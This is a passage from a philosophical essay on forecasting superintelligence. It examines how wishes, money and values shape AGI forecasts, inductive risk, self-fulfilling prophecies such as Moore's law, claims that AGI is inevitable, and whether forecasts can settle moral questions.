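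They suggest that wishes may bias predictions less than they bias many other beliefs, because people know that the outcome will show whether they were right. Fear of disappointment may also lead people to expect less of what they want most. If this is correct, the bias should be weaker for a test result due next month than for the state of the world in 2045, which many forecasters won't have to face. This inference is reasonable, but nobody has tested it on forecasts of AI.

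Krizan and Windschitl (2009) report in *Wishful Thinking about the Future* that wishes affect yes-or-no predictions differently from judgements of how likely something is. Wishes may therefore bias someone who says AGI will arrive by 2030 to a different degree from someone who puts the chance at 35 per cent.

A later study found clearer signs of bias outside the laboratory. Massey (2011) followed American football fans through a season to see whether experience would make their predictions more accurate or merely help them justify their hopes. According to Bownds's (2011) summary, the fans were as optimistic after four months of seeing which predictions came true as they had been after four weeks. Their optimism depended on how much they wanted the outcome, a result that held across four tests and many statistical controls. We shouldn't expect AI forecasters, who have no results to learn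 from, to overcome a bias that persisted in these fans through four months of weekly results.

Unlike fans and card players, however, the head of an AI company with billions of dollars to spend on building AGI has some control over the outcome. Krizan and Windschitl reviewed only studies in which people had none. A runner who badly wants to win will train harder and so is more likely to win, which makes it reasonable for her to expect more. The same reasoning partly applies to the head of an AI company.

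### Fear and money

The same bias, as Krizan and Windschitl define it, makes people think an outcome less likely when they dread it. If it were strong, people who fear superintelligence should expect it late, but many of those who expect it soonest are among the most worried. In one of the two endings of Kokotajlo's scenario, machines kill everybody. Simple wishful thinking can't explain his early date, though other motives might. For example, a warning gets more attention if the danger is close. Or the early date may cause the fear, since people have more reason to worry about a catastrophe they expect in five years than one they expect in fifty.

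Financial interests are easier to identify. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded, charged $15,000 for a nine-day course and $25,000 for a ten-week one on understanding and using accelerating technologies. Customers would have had less reason to pay if they thought he was wrong about the acceleration. AI companies have much more at stake. Sarma and colleagues observe that the companies that spend most on AI often predict AGI soonest, so their spending is not independent support for their predictions. A company may also spend heavily because it fears that a rival will build AGI first, whatever its managers believe about when AGI will arrive.

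Interests can distort the evidence as well as the forecasts. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of hard math problems for testing AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a new model's results. Traders in prediction markets may own shares in AI companies, and a rich trader can move the price on a question that few people bet on.

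Sceptics have interests too. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who argues that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, has proposed a rival design that would gain support if he were right. People also don't always forecast what would suit their employer. Sanders was working at OpenAI, a company that aims to build AGI, when he and Allyn-Feuer put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4 per cent. His job can't explain his pessimism, though it would be as wrong to believe him because he spoke against his company's interest as to disbelieve Altman because he speaks for it.

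A forecaster's motives affect how much his forecast should count as evidence. Suppose you think there is a 20 per cent chance of AGI within ten years, and the head of an AI company then announces that it will arrive by then. If he would have said this whether or not it was true, you should stay at 20 per cent. If he was one and a half times as likely to say it if it was true as if it was false, you should go up to 27 per cent. If the forecast came instead from an independent analyst who was four times as likely to make it if it was true, you should go up to 50 per cent. A forecaster's interest can make his forecast useless as evidence, but it doesn't make the opposite more likely.

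When a forecaster offers evidence that others can check, we need to rely less on the forecaster's honesty. Anyone can compare Kurzweil's figures for the price of computing with old catalogues, and what he charges for a course has no bearing on whether they are right. His estimate of how many levels separate machines from the neocortex is harder to check, so his hopes and interests matter more there. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. The company had an interest in being believed, but the dates it gave are now arriving, and people with no stake in the company can check the forecast.

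## Where values belong in a forecast

A forecaster who predicts an earlier date because he wants it to be true has made a mistake. But a good forecast of machine intelligence can't be entirely free of values. Forecasters need values to say what would count as surpassing us, and readers need them to decide what to do about a forecast. Forecasters also have to predict people's values, and those values influence which futures anyone studies.

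### What counts as surpassing us

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers replied in 2012 that such a measure will at least capture something we care about, so it would matter enormously if machines far exceeded us on it. He added that his argument may also hold for a less human-centred measure.

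A measure of intelligence that reflects no human values can easily be useless. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord ranked minds by computational class, meaning the kinds of problems they could solve in principle, and argued that ordinary computers could never create a machine of a higher class. Chalmers replied that mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same class. If so, machines might do better physics than Einstein without ever leaving that class.

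Chalmers's reply to Dennett leaves open which of the things we care about should count, and how much. Suppose the best human scores 100 for calculation and 100 for judgement, while a machine scores 180 and 60. If the two abilities count equally, the machine averages 120 and has surpassed us, but if judgement counts three times as much as calculation, it averages 90 and hasn't.

Some philosophers call a claim that combines facts and values in this way a mixed hypothesis. The choice of values needn't be arbitrary. Someone who gives judgement more weight can argue that brilliant calculation in pursuit of a foolish goal does harm, and others can respond. But forecasters should choose the weights before they see the scores, because otherwise they can pick weights that make almost any forecast appear correct.

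Forecasters also have to say which humans they mean. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out that average IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade, and thought that such growth could eventually produce superintelligence without AI. Chalmers replied that 300 years of this growth would add only 90 points, far too little for superintelligence. Even so, if the most intelligent people gained as much as everyone else, a machine 60 points above today's best mind would be 30 points below the best mind 300 years from now.

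"Absorb" is harder to define than "surpass". Suppose a machine scans a woman's brain, destroying it, and then runs a program with her memories and character. If survival means the continuation of memory and character, she has moved into the computer, but if it requires her living brain, she has died and left a copy. Chalmers believes that a program with the same computational structure as a brain would also be conscious, but a conscious copy might still be someone else. If the scan had left her brain unharmed, there would be two people with the same memories, and she would probably not agree to die just because the other would live on.

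If a billion people had such scans, one forecaster could report that machines had absorbed a billion minds, and another that a billion people had died. More data about the brains or the programs might not settle their disagreement. Forecasters can avoid it by predicting something anyone could observe, such as how many people will pay for a scan, and letting readers decide how to describe the outcome.

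### Predicting values without sharing them

A vegetarian can predict next year's beef sales. She needs to know how much other people like beef and what they will pay for it, but she doesn't have to like it herself. Forecasters of machine intelligence also have to account for other people's values, whether or not they share them, because people may decide not to build machines that surpass us, or may prevent others from building them. Forecasters therefore have to study voters and officials as well as computers.

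If a forecaster thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the American and Chinese governments will both ban superintelligence by 2035, and a 50 per cent chance that such a ban would last until 2060, she should put the chance of both at 15 per cent. She should give the same figure whether or not she wants the ban.

Forecasters who leave out people's values make technology seem beyond human control. In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) criticises a Guardian article headlined "There is no stop-button in the race of human re-engineering". He complains that, until its last lines, the article treats future technology as an irresistible force of nature, although that technology depends on what societies invest in and what people choose to adopt.

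The goals of machines may matter too. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen suggested that machines could lack values, because values need a rich environment to develop, and that this lack could slow an intelligence explosion until it levelled off. Chalmers answered that AI could have such an environment. But if machines did develop values in it, a forecaster would also have to predict those values, which might be unlike anything people want.

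### How sure is sure enough?

Scientists never have complete proof of a hypothesis, so they have to decide whether the evidence is good enough to accept it. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that this decision is partly ethical, because it depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should require much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one "inductive risk."

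Statisticians take such a risk whenever they choose a significance level. At the usual 5 per cent, about one in twenty tests of a worthless drug will seem to show that it works. A stricter level would produce fewer false alarms, but researchers would miss more drugs that work.

Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had been, before they set off the first atomic bomb, that it wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction. The philosopher Heather Douglas writes in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that several of them had realised the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and that the physicist Hans Bethe calculated that the probability was infinitesimal. She points out that few people outside the laboratory could have thought of this danger, let alone assessed it, so the scientists couldn't leave the responsibility to anyone else.

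Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied to Rudner that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. The evidence might be good enough for a vet who wants to vaccinate a monkey but too weak for a doctor who wants to vaccinate a child. The laboratory would mislead one of them by declaring the batch safe or unsafe, but it can give both the probability that the batch is free of live virus and let each decide.

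Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who gives a probability of 90 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90 per cent, and so has again decided that the evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he conceded that this was one of the most serious objections to his view. He also admitted that his view didn't fit how scientists write. Physics textbooks, for example, state the laws of electromagnetism without giving their probability.

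Douglas agrees with Rudner that stating a probability still requires a value judgement, because someone has to decide whether the estimate is reliable enough. Her best evidence comes from work scientists do long before they calculate a probability. In a 1978 study, researchers exposed rats to dioxin, a toxic chemical, for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Counting too many doubtful slides as cancer could lead to needless regulation, and counting too few could leave people unprotected. Maine weakened its water-quality standards after an industry-sponsored re-examination.

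People who test AI models have to make similar choices. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that would each take a person a week. It clearly succeeds at 40, clearly fails at 40, and the other 20 are borderline. Its success rate could be from 40 to 60 per cent, so a lenient grader would put its 50 per cent time horizon above a week and a strict one below.

The grader can report both figures, which achieves most of what Jeffrey wanted. But somebody had to decide which 20 results were doubtful, and a report can't list every such decision. Jeffrey's advice is still good for AI forecasters, because their readers include investors, parents and defence ministers, who would suffer very different losses if the forecast were wrong.

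Advisers can't always follow that advice. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the form their reports have to take. If a minister wants to know whether a risk is "low" or "serious", an adviser who thinks it could be either has to consider which mistake would be worse.

*Towards a Direct Role for Values in the Heart of Science* quotes Douglas's warning that "Values are not evidence; wishing does not make it so". She thinks values should affect how much evidence we demand before we accept a claim, but can't make the claim more likely to be true.

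Elliott (2013), in *Douglas on Values*, finds Douglas's account of these two roles ambiguous, and the roles can be hard to separate in practice. A grader who counts every doubtful result as a success, for fear of missing a dangerous ability, may be applying a cautious standard. But if she reports that the model succeeds 60 per cent of the time without mentioning that standard, readers will mistake the effect of her caution for evidence of the model's ability.

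### When a small probability is enough

A precaution that costs 1 and would avert a loss of 100 saves 100*p* on average, where *p* is the probability of the loss. It is worth taking if that saving is more than its cost, which is true when *p* is above 1 per cent. More generally, the threshold is the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would avert. The table shows how the threshold changes while the probability of the loss stays at 3 per cent.

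| Cost of the precaution | Loss it would avert | Threshold | Worth taking at 3%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% | No |
| 1 | 100 | 1% | Yes |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | Yes |
| 20 | 100 | 20% | No |

If the precaution is to delay superintelligence, the last row could represent someone who thinks the delay would cause many deaths by postponing cures. She can agree with supporters of the delay that the chance of disaster is 3 per cent and still oppose the delay. Their disagreement gives neither side a reason to change that estimate. Raising it because the disaster would be so terrible would count the stakes twice, since the threshold already reflects them.

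Jeffrey finds the same reasoning in Plato. When Meno argues that inquiry can't lead to knowledge, Socrates answers that people will be better and braver if they try. Jeffrey calculates that if knowledge has a value of 1,000 and wasted effort has a value of −1, inquiry is rational even if the chance of success is only one in a thousand. The value of knowledge can therefore justify trying without justifying the belief that one will succeed.

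Chalmers reasons similarly about machines. He writes that if there is even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it. That would still leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment. These hundred people wouldn't have to believe that superintelligence was inevitable, or even likely.

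If nobody can estimate the probability, people may be tempted to ignore it and choose the action whose worst result is least bad, a rule statisticians call minimax. In the first example, the worst result is a loss of 1 with the precaution and a loss of 100 without it. Someone following minimax would therefore take the precaution even if the true chance of losing 100 were one in a billion.

Jeffrey thought the rule might suit some situations, but objected that people who always followed it would act as if nature were hostile to them. Nature would also have to be hostile to each of them in a different way, because they fear different things. Someone who most fears a runaway superintelligence would try to stop the research, while someone who most fears dying of a disease that only a superintelligence could cure would try to speed it up.

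### Possible, probable and preferable futures

Roy Amara, who studied forecasting methods, and the sociologist Wendell Bell distinguished possible, probable and preferable futures. We need imagination to work out what could happen, evidence to judge what is likely, and values to decide what we would prefer. A future in which machines cured every disease and humans stayed in charge seems possible, and most people would probably welcome it, but that doesn't make it probable. Inferring that a future is probable because we would like it is wishful thinking. Popper called the reverse inference, that a future is good because it is probable, moral futurism.

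Researchers and their funders can't study every possible future, so they can legitimately choose the ones they care about most. Rudner noted that even scientists who want to keep values out of their methods accept that values guide the choice of a problem. According to *The Myth of Objective Scientists* in Issues in Science and Technology, Douglas thinks choosing a problem is the only decision in which values from outside science should play a direct role. For example, if the public worries about sexually transmitted diseases, the government may spend more on studying them, but the worry should not influence the results.

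These choices can mislead people who look only at what researchers publish. If funders who fear extinction pay for fifty studies of it and two of slow, uneventful progress, the imbalance reflects their fears and isn't evidence that extinction is more likely. As Betz warned about energy scenarios, we can't work out how probable an outcome is by counting the scenarios that include it.

In the early 1980s, the Canadian energy researcher John Robinson developed a method he called backcasting for studying futures that people want. A backcaster starts from a wanted future and works out what people would have to do to get there, whereas a forecaster starts from the present and asks what is likely to follow.

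For example, we might want to reach 2060 without anyone having built a superintelligence they couldn't control. To make sure of that, by 2050 inspectors might need to be able to detect any secret training run. The United States and China might have to agree by 2040 to admit the inspectors. Before they agreed, they would probably want a way to check what a computer chip was doing without exposing military or commercial secrets, so engineers would need to start work on one soon.

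Backcasting can show that we need to act sooner than we thought, though it doesn't give us the probability of reaching the future we want. It can also show that a plan won't work, for instance if nobody can find a way to detect secret training. The employees of AI companies who asked in July 2026 for the means to control the pace of research reasoned similarly, since they wanted governments to have those means before needing them.

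### Are remote futures worth worrying about?

Nordmann thinks people spend too much time on the ethics of technologies that may never exist. He objects to arguments that begin with "if this happens" and continue as though it will. For instance, if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was murder. Nordmann points out that this question easily turns into the accusation that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder, even though nobody has shown that the treatment is possible.

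Extrapolating a trend can also hide the "if" in a forecast. In 2002, paralysed patients could send 2 bits a minute through a brain–computer interface, and about four years later they could send 40. According to the minutes of one workshop, such devices might match the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann replied that no existing trend led from operating a device by concentrating to communicating thoughts. By 2023, researchers had built implants that let paralysed people communicate at around half the speed of conversation, by decoding the movements they attempt when they try to speak rather than their thoughts. The workshop's date was too early, but Nordmann's doubts about reading thoughts didn't rule out fast communication by other means.

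Nordmann makes a similar criticism of Bostrom, who wrote that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption that could well be false, so people should also consider the possibility that intelligent machines will exist within fifty years. Nordmann objects that being unable to rule something out is not enough reason to take it seriously. He is right, since we can't rule out countless fantasies either. But Bostrom asked people only to consider a possibility, and almost twenty years later that looks like good advice.

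Nordmann also argues that ethical concern is scarce and that people shouldn't waste it on incredible futures when present developments need attention. He contrasts these futures with global warming, where people first confirmed the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it.

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that it doesn't matter whether a scenario is speculative. She thinks ethicists should work on whatever does the most good, and that this can include preparing for an unlikely outcome if it would be bad enough. *The ethics of doing human enhancement ethics* (Rueda, 2023) cites her for the further point that speculation can motivate important ethical projects.

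Roache's argument works like the one for the 1 per cent threshold, except that the precaution uses ethicists' time. If that time is scarce, as Nordmann says, the threshold is higher, but the reasoning is the same. A more serious problem is that early thinking may not help. If people usually imagine a future technology wrongly, and the precaution that costs 1 therefore works only one time in ten, it saves only 10*p* on average and the threshold rises from 1 to 10 per cent.

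Speculation has a different use in moral theory. Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagined a "God Machine" that would monitor everyone's thoughts in 2050 and change the intentions of anyone about to cause great harm. They used it to argue that losing the freedom to do serious wrong is not regrettable if the benefits are great enough. Their argument doesn't depend on whether anyone builds the machine. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic*, accepts such examples in moral theory if the theory is meant to cover extreme cases. He finds them harder to justify in applied ethics, where they can distract people from more urgent issues.

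A philosopher can therefore test a theory of value against superintelligence without believing that superintelligence is coming. But a government deciding whether to restrict it needs estimates of how likely it is and how soon it could arrive. Rueda calls the kind of ethics suited to such decisions "anticipatory", because it combines ethical analysis with foresight and tries to match plausible or possible futures with desirable ones.

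Nordmann suggests asking why we should accept a particular promise about the future now, instead of asking what the future will bring. Even people who think superintelligence is centuries away can ask this of the companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI today. They can also ask it of a government that argues, "If our rival builds superintelligence first, we will be at its mercy, so we must build it first." The first part of this argument may be true even if the rival is nowhere near succeeding.

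## Whether a forecast can change what it foretells

People who believe that superintelligence is coming may invest in it, race to build it or try to ban it. Each response changes how likely superintelligence is, so a forecast of machine intelligence can help cause or prevent what it describes.

### The rumour and the bank

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes an invented bank that is sound until a rumour spreads in 1932 that it can't pay its depositors. They rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He thought this happened only in human affairs. Predicting the return of Halley's comet, for example, doesn't alter its orbit.

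Someone who starts a rumour that a bank will fail can later cite its closure as proof that they were right, even if the rumour caused it. So a successful forecast doesn't always show that the forecaster had good grounds for it. If machines surpass us in 2045, Kurzweil will have been right about the date, but we would still have to ask how much of the money spent on building them came from people who had read him.

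Merton also described two nations that believe war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, both stockpile weapons, and the expectation of war helps cause it. In a footnote he mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which leads people to act in ways that keep it from coming true. Most warnings are meant to do this. If governments prevent a disaster because someone predicted it, the fact that it didn't happen doesn't show that the warning was foolish.

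A self-fulfilling prophecy stops only when people abandon the belief that started it, and Merton doubted that information campaigns could persuade them to. His main example was the American labour unions that excluded Black workers because they saw them as strikebreakers. The exclusion kept Black workers out of so many jobs that many had little choice but to take the jobs of workers on strike. In industries where unions began to admit them, Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared. Changing the union rules ended a pattern that argument had not, which suggests that two governments that each expect the other to build a superintelligence may need inspections more than reassuring speeches.

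A sound bank can fail merely because enough people think it will, but belief alone can't make a machine work. Decades of confidence, for example, haven't yet given us commercial fusion power. Belief can speed up a technology by attracting money and talent, but only if the technology is feasible.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

The handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) notes that Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect". In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), the economists Grunberg and Modigliani proved that a correct public forecast can exist despite this effect. The effect seems to make one impossible because people will also react to a forecast that has been adjusted for their reaction, so the forecaster would have to keep adjusting it forever.

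Suppose that publishing a probability *p* of superintelligence by some date makes the true probability 0.2 + 0.5*p*. (The figures in this section are illustrative, since nobody has measured how people react to such forecasts.) If a forecaster publishes 20 per cent, the true probability becomes 30 per cent. If she then publishes 30 per cent, it becomes 35 per cent, and if she publishes 35 per cent, it becomes 37.5 per cent. As she keeps adjusting, her forecast approaches 40 per cent, the only one that stays correct after publication, since 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. A company that announced 80 per cent would raise the true probability to 60 per cent, but its forecast would still be too high.

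Repeatedly adjusting a forecast doesn't always lead to a correct one. If a high forecast alarms people into preventing the event, so that publishing a probability of *p* makes the true probability 1 − *p*, then publishing 20 per cent makes it 80, and publishing 80 makes it 20. The forecaster could alternate between the two forever, even though a forecast of 50 per cent would be correct. *Reflexive Prediction*, a later reply to a critic of the theorem, identifies this kind of endless regress as the original reason for thinking correct public forecasts might be impossible.

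Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains that two conditions guarantee that a correct forecast exists: the quantities involved stay within limits, and the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. A probability always meets the first condition because it lies between 0 and 1. The second condition means that a graph of the resulting probability against the published probability is an unbroken line. A line that crosses the whole graph without a break must meet the diagonal on which the two probabilities are equal, and that point is a correct forecast.

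People's reactions may change abruptly as the forecast rises, however. Suppose that belief below 40 per cent leaves the chance of superintelligence at 10 per cent, because few people invest, while belief above 40 per cent sets off a race and raises the chance to 80 per cent. Forecasts of 10 and 80 per cent would both be accurate if people believed them, so a forecaster couldn't choose between them on accuracy alone. If instead low forecasts made people careless and raised the chance to 80 per cent, while high ones led to a ban and cut it to 10 per cent, no forecast would be accurate once people believed it.

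If a forecaster has two accurate answers, it would be more honest to publish both, with their conditions, than to publish only the one with the better consequences. Choosing an answer for its consequences would be using the forecast to steer people, and anyone who noticed would have reason to stop believing her. She could instead publish 10 per cent if most people expect little to happen and 80 per cent if they expect a race, which would show her readers that the outcome depended partly on them.

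Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect most others to do, like depositors in a bank run, from "hermits", who do the opposite, like drivers who avoid the road they expect to be busy. In a group of only trackers, a forecast can be correct if everyone believes it, even if the forecaster couldn't have predicted the outcome privately. The main obstacle is getting people to believe it. A country that would build a superintelligence only if it expected its rival to do so is a tracker, so a race between two such countries is more like a bank run than a traffic jam.

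To find the correct public forecast, the forecaster has to know exactly how people will react to it, including how far they will believe her. In the first example, if people reacted only half as strongly, the true probability would be 0.2 + 0.25*p* and the correct forecast would be about 27 per cent instead of 40. Palacio-Vera points out that forecasters may never have this knowledge. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also found that where the economy is itself uncertain, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg and Modigliani refuted the claim that correct public forecasts are impossible, but they gave AI forecasters no practical way to find one.

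### Moore's law as a target

Moore's law is the most famous supposed case of a self-fulfilling forecast in technology. Making a chip takes many steps that depend on one another, so a manufacturer can't improve one step unless the firms that supply its tools and materials improve theirs in time. With a shared forecast, they can all know what to have ready and when. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian David Brock compares Moore's law to an act of Congress. In his view, the industry's leading institutions in effect agreed to keep it going because it helped them coordinate. Kelly, by contrast, thinks the law comes from the materials themselves, and that people can do little to speed it up and perhaps not much to slow it down.

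The history doesn't fit either view neatly. Mollick (2006) shows in *Establishing Moore's Law* that the law looks so accurate partly because people kept changing it. In 1965 Moore predicted from five data points that the number of components on the most economical chip would double every year for at least a decade. In 1975 he changed this to every two years. He also left the chips of 1965 to 1968 off his graph because they were less complex than the technology allowed. Later writers applied the law to memory chips and then to processor speed.

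The forecast probably did little to cause the early growth. Moore told Mollick that he didn't think anybody had planned their business around his 1975 prediction or even taken notice of it. Firms built their production schedules around the trend only later.

Mollick gives Japanese competition much of the credit for keeping up the pace. Between 1976 and 1979 the Japanese government brought together five electronics companies to improve their manufacturing, and paid 40 per cent of the cost. American firms then ran into technical trouble with the next generation of memory chips. Earlier, such trouble would have delayed the whole generation, but this time Japanese firms upgraded an older design and reached the market almost two years ahead of most of their American rivals. Companies that fell behind now lost their customers, which also made it risky to try to leap ahead, because ambitious new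 methods took longer to get working. By the mid-1980s people in the industry identified the resulting pace with Moore's law.

This counts against the strongest version of Kelly's view, since without the Japanese programme the new chips would probably have come later. But it also doesn't fit a pure self-fulfilling prophecy well, because firms had to keep up with their competitors whether or not they believed Moore. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* adds that solar cells, batteries and DNA sequencing have also become exponentially cheaper, and infers that such progress is somehow part of technology itself, though its pace may depend on the society. Kurzweil's figures also show computing becoming steadily cheaper for decades before Moore's article. The forecast was therefore not necessary for the trend, though it may have made the trend more regular once suppliers and manufacturers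 began to plan around it.

### How promises become requirements

Sociologists have studied how expectations affect technologies that don't exist yet. Van Lente's central claim in *Promising technology* (1993) is that promises turn into requirements. For example, a researcher tells a ministry that a new material could halve the cost of batteries. The ministry funds a programme and writes the promised saving into its goals. Other countries hear of the programme and start their own to avoid falling behind. The researcher now has to deliver what was at first only a possibility, and anyone who wants to stop has to explain why. Van Lente and his colleague Arie Rip called such shared expectations "prospective structures", because they set out roles that people then fill.

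One of van Lente's cases was the worldwide race for high-definition television. European governments and companies, afraid of losing the market to Japan, spent heavily on their own system. They gave it up in 1993, after American engineers showed that digital television could do better. The expectation started a race, and high-definition television eventually arrived, but not in the form that most of the early competitors had paid for.

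Grunberg and Modigliani considered a single public forecast, but *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* stresses that anticipation in science and technology also happens informally. Company announcements, funding applications and conversations between engineers all contain forecasts, so it is hard to tell how much effect any one of them has. No study has isolated the effect of predictions of superintelligence on the effort to build it.

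Fisher and Severini nevertheless argue that the belief that AGI is inevitable reinforces itself. People who hold it are under great pressure to build AGI first, and if AGI does become inevitable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. Fisher and Severini also think that recognising how hard such a forecast is to justify would give governments and companies more room to influence what happens.

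Their argument is plausible, but a belief that AGI is inevitable starts a race only if rivals also expect to gain from building it, as in the games between two countries. Someone who thought AGI would arrive whatever he did, and who didn't care who built it, could save his money and wait.

### Who gains from talk of inevitability?

James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks that calling AGI inevitable serves the people who build AI. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, he calls this "the manufacture of inevitability". In his account, executives say that AGI is coming whether we like it or not, and the press reports each improvement in a chatbot as a step towards it. Investors then fund the companies because AGI seems near, researchers join them because the future seems to be there, and governments delay regulation for fear of handicapping their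 own firms. Because the prediction draws staff and funding towards AGI and away from other kinds of AI research, the future comes to match it.

He suspects that forecasts of five to twenty years persist because they justify huge investment now and delay having to answer for the results. He thinks warnings of extinction can also help AI companies by making them look like humanity's reluctant guardians and drawing attention away from workers whom software already monitors and fires. To him, the important question is who benefits from making us believe AGI is coming.

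As with any forecaster who has a stake in the outcome, the answer doesn't settle whether the forecast is true. O'Sullivan's account of the money is easier to accept than his account of the warnings. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fisher and Severini recount that less than two weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres cited such warnings when he proposed steps towards governing AI globally. The calls for restraint in 2025 and 2026 also came from people who took superintelligence seriously.

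O'Sullivan himself lists rules that governments wrote with future systems in mind. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to share technical information with the government, and the European Union's AI Act has a section on the wider risks of such models. He complains that governments are addressing speculative dangers while existing systems harm people. That may be a fair criticism of their priorities, but it is odd that a story supposed to protect the largest developers led to rules that bind them. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

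The charge fits claims of inevitability better than it fits warnings. People who warn that superintelligence could kill us, and that we must prevent it, assume that we have a choice, which people who say it is coming whatever anyone does deny. The same executive may say both, and both may attract investors, but only the claim of inevitability gives legislators a reason to give up. Like many of the people who issue the warnings, O'Sullivan wants developers to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them, and countries to agree on limits to the most dangerous research.

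### Predicting one's own decision

When the head of an AI company says that superintelligence is inevitable, he is partly forecasting his own decisions. MacIntyre argued that people can't predict their choices before making them. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi made the stronger claim, summed up in Levi's slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction", that someone who is still deciding can't even assign probabilities to her options.

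One argument for this starts from the usual way of measuring how strongly people believe something, which is to ask what odds they would accept in a bet. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to go to the cinema, and someone offers to sell her a bet that pays £100 if she goes. She may well buy it for £60 and then go, because going now earns her £40. The price she will pay depends on how much she minds going, so it doesn't measure how likely she thought she was to go. Spohn also argued that the probability that she will go is useless to her, because to decide she needs to know only what would follow from going and from staying at home, and how good each would be.

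Levi added that she can eliminate her choice by predicting it. If she is certain that she will do whatever is best, and has worked out that going is best, she is certain that she won't stay at home. He held that staying at home is then no longer an option from her point of view, so she has nothing left to decide.

In 2002 the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz examined the arguments about betting and usefulness and concluded that deliberation needn't exclude self-prediction. The cinema bet may show only that betting is a poor way to measure this kind of belief. People also seem to have such beliefs. A man who has ordered coffee every morning for ten years can be nearly sure that he will order it today, even while he reads the menu. If he had no idea how likely he was to order it, he would also have no idea how likely he was to have a cup in front of him in ten minutes. Levi seems to confuse what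 someone won't do with what she can't, since the woman could still stay at home even if she were sure she wouldn't.

These objections are strong, but Spohn's point about usefulness still holds for most decisions. Suppose a company puts the chance of superintelligence by 2040 at 95 per cent if it continues its research and 70 per cent if it stops. If it is 80 per cent sure that it will continue, its overall forecast is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70, or 90 per cent. That figure already includes the company's own expected decision to continue, so its directors can't use it to argue that superintelligence is practically inevitable whatever they decide. To decide whether to continue, they should compare 95 per cent with 70 per cent and ask whether superintelligence would be good or bad. They don't need to know how likely they are to continue.

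There is an exception when one's own inclination is evidence about someone else. If two rival companies think alike, and one notices itself leaning towards building, it has some reason to expect the other is too. Even then, the first company is using the prediction to learn about its rival, and it still has to make its own choice.

A developer can therefore reasonably say, "If we stop, others will continue." This is a conditional forecast about other people, and evidence can support or undermine it. But a developer who has the power to stop and says "We will inevitably build it" is describing a decision as if it were a fact about the future, without giving a reason for the decision.

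Not everyone in an organisation has that power. An engineer can predict that her company will continue regardless of what she says, and a legislator can predict how the others will vote. Leaders can also predict their own later choices, since Spohn's and Levi's objections don't apply to decisions one isn't making yet. A smoker who expects to give in this evening can throw the cigarettes away this morning. Similarly, a government that expects to abandon a pause as soon as a rival seems to be catching up has a reason to commit itself now, for example through a treaty that would be hard to leave.

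American and Chinese officials may each have good reason to predict that the other country will build a superintelligence. But if their governments negotiate a ban, they are deciding together whether either country will build one, and they can't settle that by predicting that both will.

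## Whether machine succession would be good, and whether anyone needs it

Governments deciding whether to build a superintelligence have to ask whether the result would be good and whether anyone needs it. Some people see no point in asking, because they think machines will take over regardless of the answers.

### Is the winning side right?

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper attributed a version of moral futurism to Marx. Marx expected the working class to win, and Popper read him as holding that its morality was right for that reason. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Popper saw no fundamental difference between this and Hegel's defence of whatever power already exists. A rebel who supports a revolution because it will win is siding with power, like a courtier who supports the king because he rules now, and Popper remarked that such people could call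 each other cowards.

Whether to adopt the morality of the future is a moral question, so we can't answer it with a forecast. A German who correctly predicted in 1932 that Hitler would take power could not have concluded from that prediction whether it was right to help him.

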